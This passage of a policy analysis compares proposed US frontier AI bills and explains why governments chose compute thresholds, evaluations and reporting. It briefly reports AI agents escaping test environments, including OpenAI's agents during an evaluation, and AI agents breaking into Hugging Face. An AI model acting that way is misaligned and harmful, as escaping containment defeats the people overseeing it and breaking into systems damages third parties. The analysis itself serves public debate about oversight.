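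The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before developers use them internally and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The MONITOR and SAFE entries below follow the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, which gives no compute threshold for either.

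| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or assesses | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Who can block a model | July: Commerce Secretary, by temporary order; November: the government | The government, whose approval is needed before release | Commerce Secretary |
| Coverage | July: over 10^26 operations, with financial tiers | Advanced models | Frontier models |
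| Liability | July: civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for most breaches | None mentioned | Developers liable for unintended actions of their models against third parties |
| Limits on pace | None | None mentioned | CAISI could limit growth in capabilities or in development inputs |
| State law | July: no new state rules on three subjects; November: stronger laws stay | Stronger laws stay | Stronger laws stay |

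SAFE's limits on pace are new. CAISI could require a company to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim concluded that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Compute is one of the main inputs, so CAISI could presumably cap it too. A cap would limit training itself, as the pause letter had asked in 2023, whereas earlier laws and orders used a compute threshold to decide who had duties.

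Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed something similar in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposed a general pause but wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The wait would give testers time to look for problems before a flawed model could influence its successor, but somebody would have to define "much stronger", a problem the pause letter also had.

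### Objections to the bills

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulation can entrench large companies, as Anderljung and colleagues conceded in 2023. But Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is a lot to give up for an advantage over smaller rivals. The July FRONTIER bill reduces the burden on newcomers by reserving most duties for companies that have spent at least $1 billion, a point its sponsors made in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Capture seems more likely later, if verifiers come to depend on a few wealthy clients. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the verifiers' independence.

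A power to block models could also give a president the kind of leverage that Conner and the James Madison Institute feared. That danger exists even if Congress does nothing, because the administration has already blocked models under export law. The July FRONTIER bill would at least make the administration explain its reasons and defend them in court. Licensing under MONITOR would involve the government in every covered release, including those nobody considers dangerous, so its safeguards against delay and favouritism would matter more.

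SAFE has the strictest duties, and the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders under it almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. If the largest training runs kept doubling every six months, they would grow eightfold in that time. Some delay is unavoidable, since CAISI would have to hire evaluators and write standards, and the Atlantic Council article described it as underfunded and without a confirmed director. Congress could bring forward the duties that need few new staff, such as incident reporting, and give CAISI longer to prepare the rest.

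## Why these three tools were chosen and what they left out

The bills that members of Congress proposed in late 2026 would introduce licences, liability and limits on the pace of development. People had asked for versions of all three in 2023, but the rules that governments adopted in the meantime relied mainly on compute thresholds, model evaluations and incident reports. Five explanations are plausible. Lawmakers may have picked what they could measure, or what a small group of researchers had ready for them. Leading companies may have steered them towards rules that matched existing practice. Governments may have had the legal power to ask questions but not to set standards. Or these tools may be what survived political bargaining. Several explanations can be true at once, but each would have shaped the laws differently.

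### What lawmakers could measure

Drafts of the rules on which models a law covers dropped vague tests and kept countable ones, as we would expect if ease of measurement decided what was chosen. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained that nobody knew what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Seven months later, Spain wanted the EU's top tier to depend on capabilities, but conceded that nobody could measure them properly and fell back on compute. In California, Senator Wiener removed a test based on a model's expected performance from SB 1047.

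Pistillo and colleagues list several advantages of using compute as a measure, and timing probably matters most to a lawmaker. A developer can estimate the total compute before training and an inspector can verify it afterwards, which is true of few other measures.

But the ease of measuring compute cannot explain what governments asked of companies above the threshold. A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would be as easy to check as a duty to report them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute thresholds as the trigger for a pause. It argues that evaluations are unsuitable for this purpose because testers can look only for failures they have thought of. Regulators would use test results to decide where to set the threshold. Heim and Koessler had proposed nearly the reverse, using compute to select the models and tests to determine the safeguards.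 Both plans use a compute threshold, so relying on compute did not force governments to choose the milder plan.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises governments to decide what outcome they want before designing a threshold. The EU did this only in part, since its threshold could be meant to track either a fixed level of ability or the most advanced models. Operations are easy to count, which probably let negotiators agree on a figure before they agreed on its purpose. Trump's 2026 order is a clear exception to this pattern because it relies on classified tests instead of compute.

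### What researchers had ready

If lawmakers took what a small community offered them, their laws should contain that community's numbers and ideas. The figure of 10^26 operations fits this explanation well. Anderljung and colleagues published it in July 2023, Alstott of RAND repeated it to the Senate in September, and Biden signed an executive order containing it in October. That month RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

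Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded RAND, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Each of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced a plan to license AI, had one who came straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the fellows' salaries. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

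The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains fellows and places them in government. Open Philanthropy incubated it and gave almost $3 million for its 2022 class. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that he had run the programme independently, that fellows and their host offices chose the work, and that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. In his experience, some people who had worked at AI companies were quite critical of them.

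Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Horizon replied that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that it does not screen them for their views. It has placed nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

Zwetsloot's rules would stop a donor from giving orders, but a donor can also influence policy by paying for people who already share its concerns. Measuring how much the fellows mattered would require comparing the offices that hosted them with similar offices that did not, which neither article does. Their influence seems to have had limits, since Congress had enacted none of the main frontier AI bills by early December 2026, three years after Politico's report, and licensing had not become law.

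The researchers had also proposed much more than governments adopted. Alstott wanted officials to have the power to hold back an unsafe model, and Anderljung and colleagues would have barred the release of the most dangerous ones. Their work helps explain the origin of the 10^26 threshold, but not why companies that crossed it mostly just had to provide information.

### What companies preferred

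If the rules were written to suit the leading companies, they should resemble what those companies already do and leave out what they opposed. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) used 17 interviews with policy experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States, to study how companies influence AI policy. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions lawmakers consider, as an important means of influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence through academia in 10.

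An executive at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that Anthropic's scaling policy and the White House commitments of 2023 "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want their current practices written into law because they would avoid new costs while competitors would have to catch up. SB 53 supports this explanation better than any other law. It mainly requires safety frameworks, which several large developers had already published, and leaves out the stricter duties of SB 1047.

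Compute thresholds fit the explanation less well. In three interviews, experts said companies had pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models. One expert described industry attempts to raise the EU's threshold so that it covered fewer models. Google argued in Brussels against any compute threshold. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. The companies seem to have had more success in shaping the duties than in choosing which models the duties applied to.

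People often accuse the leading companies of seeking strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Wei and colleagues found that their experts had little concern about this, and that most worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition. One, an economist, thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant to new competitors when a training run could cost a billion dollars. That argument is weaker for a threshold of 10^25 operations, which costs about $10 million to reach on Clark's assumptions.

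The interviews have other limits. They took place in January and February 2024, before any of the state laws, and included nobody employed by a developer of general-purpose models. The first author was a fellow at RAND, which had contributed to Biden's order. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture strictly, as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. Their experts named 14 public goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation, so they could easily disagree about whether a given law was captured. Most did not think American policy had been captured at that point.

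In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues took a much darker view and urged the public to treat capture as an emergency. They sorted the methods of influence into 27 types, such as lobbying and moving staff between government and industry, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common accompanying argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

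These counts describe news coverage, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. They took 25 of the 100 articles from a collection that experts had assembled on the subject and the other 75 from a systematic search of Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. Two people labelled each article separately, and for 35 articles they had no label in common until they discussed them. The research is more useful as a catalogue of methods than as evidence about a particular law. Birhane and colleagues do agree with Wei and colleagues that companies mostly press for lighter regulation.

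Companies also have far more money for this than the foundations do. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, Lazzaro reported, more than 20 times what Open Philanthropy gave for that year's fellows. Much of that lobbying must have concerned subjects other than AI.

In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that outside evaluators could certify themselves and would compete to offer the least troublesome audit. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement. The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois without letting the department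 set its own standards.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The draft's provisions on security and on failures to contain a model, among others, were stronger than those of the July FRONTIER Act. Anthropic also had reason to want a court between itself and the Commerce Department, which had forced its models offline that June. Still, evaluators who certify themselves would offer the public little protection. The episode is good evidence that even a company that asks for regulation will try to limit regulators' power over it.

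### What existing law allowed

Biden's order is the best evidence that legal powers shaped the choice of tools, since it rested on a defence law that let officials ask questions but not set safety standards. If a lack of legal power had been the main obstacle everywhere, legislatures should have gone further, because they can create new powers. The EU did, but California required only published plans when it could have imposed a duty of care.

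The Fable 5 shutdown also shows that export law already gave American officials some power over conduct. That power was crude, and a government that wanted reliable safety standards would still have needed a new statute.

Courts can also regulate conduct. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a judge in a negligence case could treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm. Compute would then have legal consequences without a statutory threshold, although victims could normally sue only after being harmed.

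### What survived bargaining

The two state bills with the strictest duties lost those duties. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, and New York replaced most of its original RAISE Act after Governor Hochul objected. Negotiators in Brussels dropped a proposed role for independent auditors. A high compute threshold may have helped the remaining provisions survive, because universities, start-ups and most ordinary businesses fell below it and had less reason to oppose them.

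Bargaining also sometimes strengthened the rules. EU negotiators lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, which brought more models into the top tier. Illinois legislators started from California's approach and added annual audits. Biden's order never went through a legislature, yet it also relied on compute thresholds and evaluations. Political resistance therefore explains what was left out much better than it explains why these tools were available.

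The five explanations account for different parts of the result. Researchers gave lawmakers a measure they could use, training compute, and its practical advantages made it hard to replace. Because of the limits of the Defense Production Act, Biden's order could only require companies to provide information. In California and New York, opposition from companies and governors then led to the removal of most of the duties that would have restricted what developers could do.

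### What became of the early requests

The table tracks six requests from the early calls and the proposals that soon followed. "Returned" means that members of Congress proposed the measure again in 2026. None of these bills had become law by early December.

| Request | Laws and orders before the 2026 bills | Bills of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control | Biden's order named the danger; the EU Code makes developers assess it; California's duty to report it generally begins only when someone is hurt | FRONTIER's July text would require reports even without an injury | Kept as a risk to assess, reduced as a duty |
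| Slow the pace of development | No limit | SAFE would let CAISI limit the growth of capabilities or of inputs such as compute | Dropped, then returned |
| License powerful models | No licence that depends on passing a safety test; New York requires only a filing | MONITOR would require approval before release | Dropped, then returned |
| Make developers liable | California rejected a specific duty of care and left ordinary negligence law in place | SAFE would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Dropped, then returned |
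| Control models used only inside companies | Biden's order required reports on planned training; California requires confidential summaries of any risk assessments | SAFE would put government testers inside companies before internal use | Reduced, then returned |
| Reach international agreement | Declarations and voluntary promises at Bletchley and Seoul | No treaty | Reduced |

Limits on pace have the most direct link to 2023. The pause letter, as reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), quoted OpenAI's view that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute". The signatories answered, "That point is now." SAFE would let a government agency impose such a limit, whereas OpenAI had imagined an agreement among developers. No government adopted either version in the three years between the letter and SAFE,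 although a limit on compute would have been easy to define as a number of computing operations.

Suppose a developer's largest training run used 10^26 operations and a regulator let that figure at most double each year. After three years, the limit would be 8 × 10^26. Without the limit, a developer that doubled its compute every six months would reach 6.4 × 10^27 in the same time, eight times as much. Better training methods would still make models more capable within the limit, which may be why SAFE would also let CAISI restrict the growth of capabilities directly. That restriction would be harder to enforce because there is no agreed unit of capability.

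International agreement has made the least progress. The extinction statement of May 2023 had more than 350 signatories (Goudarzi 2023), but the governments that met at Bletchley that November produced only a declaration. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues that the compute thresholds in national laws at least set a precedent for a treaty. The thresholds would give negotiators a common unit, but a treaty would also need a way to inspect data centres in countries that distrust one another. Neither the EU's Act nor California's law offers a model for such inspections.

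### The complaint that the rules do not limit danger

In September 2026, 20 organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of stronger state laws. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies and Girish Sastry, whose 2024 paper with Heim had set out the case for governing AI through compute.

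The argument behind the letter is strong. A company in California can find a serious danger in its model, publish a summary and release the model anyway if its own framework allows it. Disclosure protects people who can act on it, such as a driver who reads that a car has bad brakes and buys another. But nobody can opt out of an epidemic that a model helped to start. The people at risk have no contract with the developer and may never have heard of the model.

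This complaint is less accurate about the EU, where the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk. The letter also asks Congress to let the government set standards but leaves out the hardest part, which is proposing one, such as a maximum chance of a catastrophe or a score that a model must not exceed. Musk's request to the governors in 2017 had a similar gap, but a regulator in 2026 could start from several years of test results and company frameworks. It would not need perfect knowledge to forbid the riskiest practices, such as running dangerous tests in an environment that agents have already escaped.

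The power to set binding standards could be abused politically, as Conner feared. Officials could also approve an inadequate test, which would then protect the developer in court. These risks do not show that disclosure is enough.

### The complaint that the rules neglect present harms

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the DAIR Institute, a research organisation that Timnit Gebru founded. They objected that the letter focused on imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms that AI was already causing. The harms they named were worker exploitation, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

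Gebru and colleagues also proposed requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and ensuring that people always know when they are looking at synthetic media. Builders would be accountable for what their products did. People affected by the systems, such as immigrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs, would have a say in the rules. Mitchell, who also signed the statement, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

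The strongest form of this argument is that lawmakers have limited time. A government that spends two years defining a threshold for future models has fewer staff and less political support left to deal with hiring software that rejects qualified people today. Investigators can also identify the people whom present systems harm and measure the damage.

Safety tests may also make a harmful product seem safe. Deepak P. (2024) warns in *AI Safety* that the concept can give exploitative AI "a veneer of safety". A company could truthfully announce that its model had passed every test for weapons and cyberattacks while customers used the model to deny people benefits unfairly. The public might not realize that "safe" referred only to weapons and cyberattacks.

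The EU's record partly supports this complaint, because discrimination is not among the Code's four named risks and the EU postponed its rules for uses such as hiring. But neither fact proves that concern about catastrophes displaced the other rules. Companies had their own reasons to resist rules on discrimination and data, and would have resisted them even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Wei and colleagues interviewed an AI ethics researcher who blamed the companies for drawing attention towards text and image generation and away from policing, military use and surveillance.

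Some of what Gebru and colleagues wanted did become law. The EU's rules on documentation and training-data summaries apply to general-purpose models of any size, though they require less than the full disclosure the group called for in its statement.

By July 2026 AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she criticised the letter, and it was no longer reasonable to call loss of control hypothetical, as it had been in 2023. Gebru and colleagues were still right that accountability belongs "not with the artifacts but with their builders", and California's suit against OpenAI makes much the same claim. A duty of care would serve both groups, since it could apply to a company whose agents attack a third party and to one whose product discriminates.

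### The complaint that speculative fears became real burdens

Those who think the rules do too much argue that a company has to pay for lawyers, tests and delays now to prevent a catastrophe that might never have happened. They also argue that once an agency exists to administer a threshold, its staff and the auditors it supports have an interest in keeping the threshold. Officials may never learn that they were too cautious, because nobody sees the loss from a useful product that was never built.

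*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from a new technology may expose the public to regulatory capture. Knowing that they lack expertise, they turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies. The argument applies well to safety frameworks, which companies wrote before any legislature required them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that established professions, as well as AI companies, might capture a regulator. AI threatens the incomes of established groups in medicine, law, education, finance and the media. A central agency created to prevent catastrophes could come under pressure to protect these professions too, for example by restricting a model that gives cheap legal advice. A narrow definition of catastrophic risk, like the one in California's law, offers some protection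 against this, but a later legislature could widen it.

The reporting rules have cost large developers little so far, though the Illinois audits will cost more. The heaviest known burden was the Fable 5 shutdown, an improvised intervention that no compute threshold triggered. It supports the case for clear law as much as the case against regulation.

Whether even a small cost is worthwhile depends on a number that nobody has. Suppose a law costs 30 companies $2 million a year each, or $60 million in total, and might help prevent a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage:

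$60 million / $100 billion = 0.06%

The law would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of the disaster in a given year by 0.06 percentage points. No study could detect so small a change, so neither supporters nor opponents can prove whether the law works. The case for it is strongest where the duties are cheap or where people have already seen the danger. By late 2026 people had seen cyberattacks and agents escaping tests, but the evidence that an amateur could use a model to start an epidemic was still indirect.

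### Whether a first step led to stronger rules

Defenders of the modest rules say that a government has to be able to identify models before it can control them. They argue that thresholds, tests and published frameworks gave lawmakers definitions to reuse and gave officials some experience, and that stronger duties could follow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly recommended that governments revise or replace thresholds as circumstances changed.

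The later laws and bills support this defence. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations reappeared in SB 53 and in the July FRONTIER Act. Illinois took California's published frameworks and added auditors to check them. The SAFE Act outline that its sponsors released in November includes safety frameworks and incident reports alongside much stronger measures.

Lawmakers considered strong rules early, rejected them, adopted weaker ones and returned to the strong ones only in 2026, so regulation did not move steadily from information to control. Altman proposed licensing in May 2023, five months before Biden's order, and the California Legislature passed SB 1047 a year before it passed SB 53.

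Alarming events seem to have prompted that return. Mythos had already drawn Representative Trahan into the subject, but Roll Call reported that a safety group objected that her June draft with Obernolte did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The break-in at Hugging Face followed. The coalition letter in September cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies wrote their own rules while "their own models break out of test environments". Beyer also mentioned recent incidents and experts' warnings. By December, Hashim and colleagues wrote, politicians' vague statements had turned into detailed bills within a few months. The November elections may have helped too, since the sponsors released their outline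 two weeks after Democrats won control of Congress.

The reporting laws contributed little to this change, since California's did not cover the break-in. Evaluations contributed more, though partly by accident, because OpenAI's agents escaped during one. Anthropic presumably also relied on its own tests when it decided Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. Developers would probably have run many of these tests without a law.

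A modest law can replace a stronger one. If SB 53 had not existed, Governor Hochul would have had no ready alternative to New York's stricter bill, although she might still have vetoed it. Anthropic's leaked draft could have had a similar effect nationwide, because it would have overridden state laws without letting a federal agency set stricter standards later. SAFE, which Jacobs described as "a floor – not a ceiling", would leave states free to add protections, as Illinois did when it required audits.
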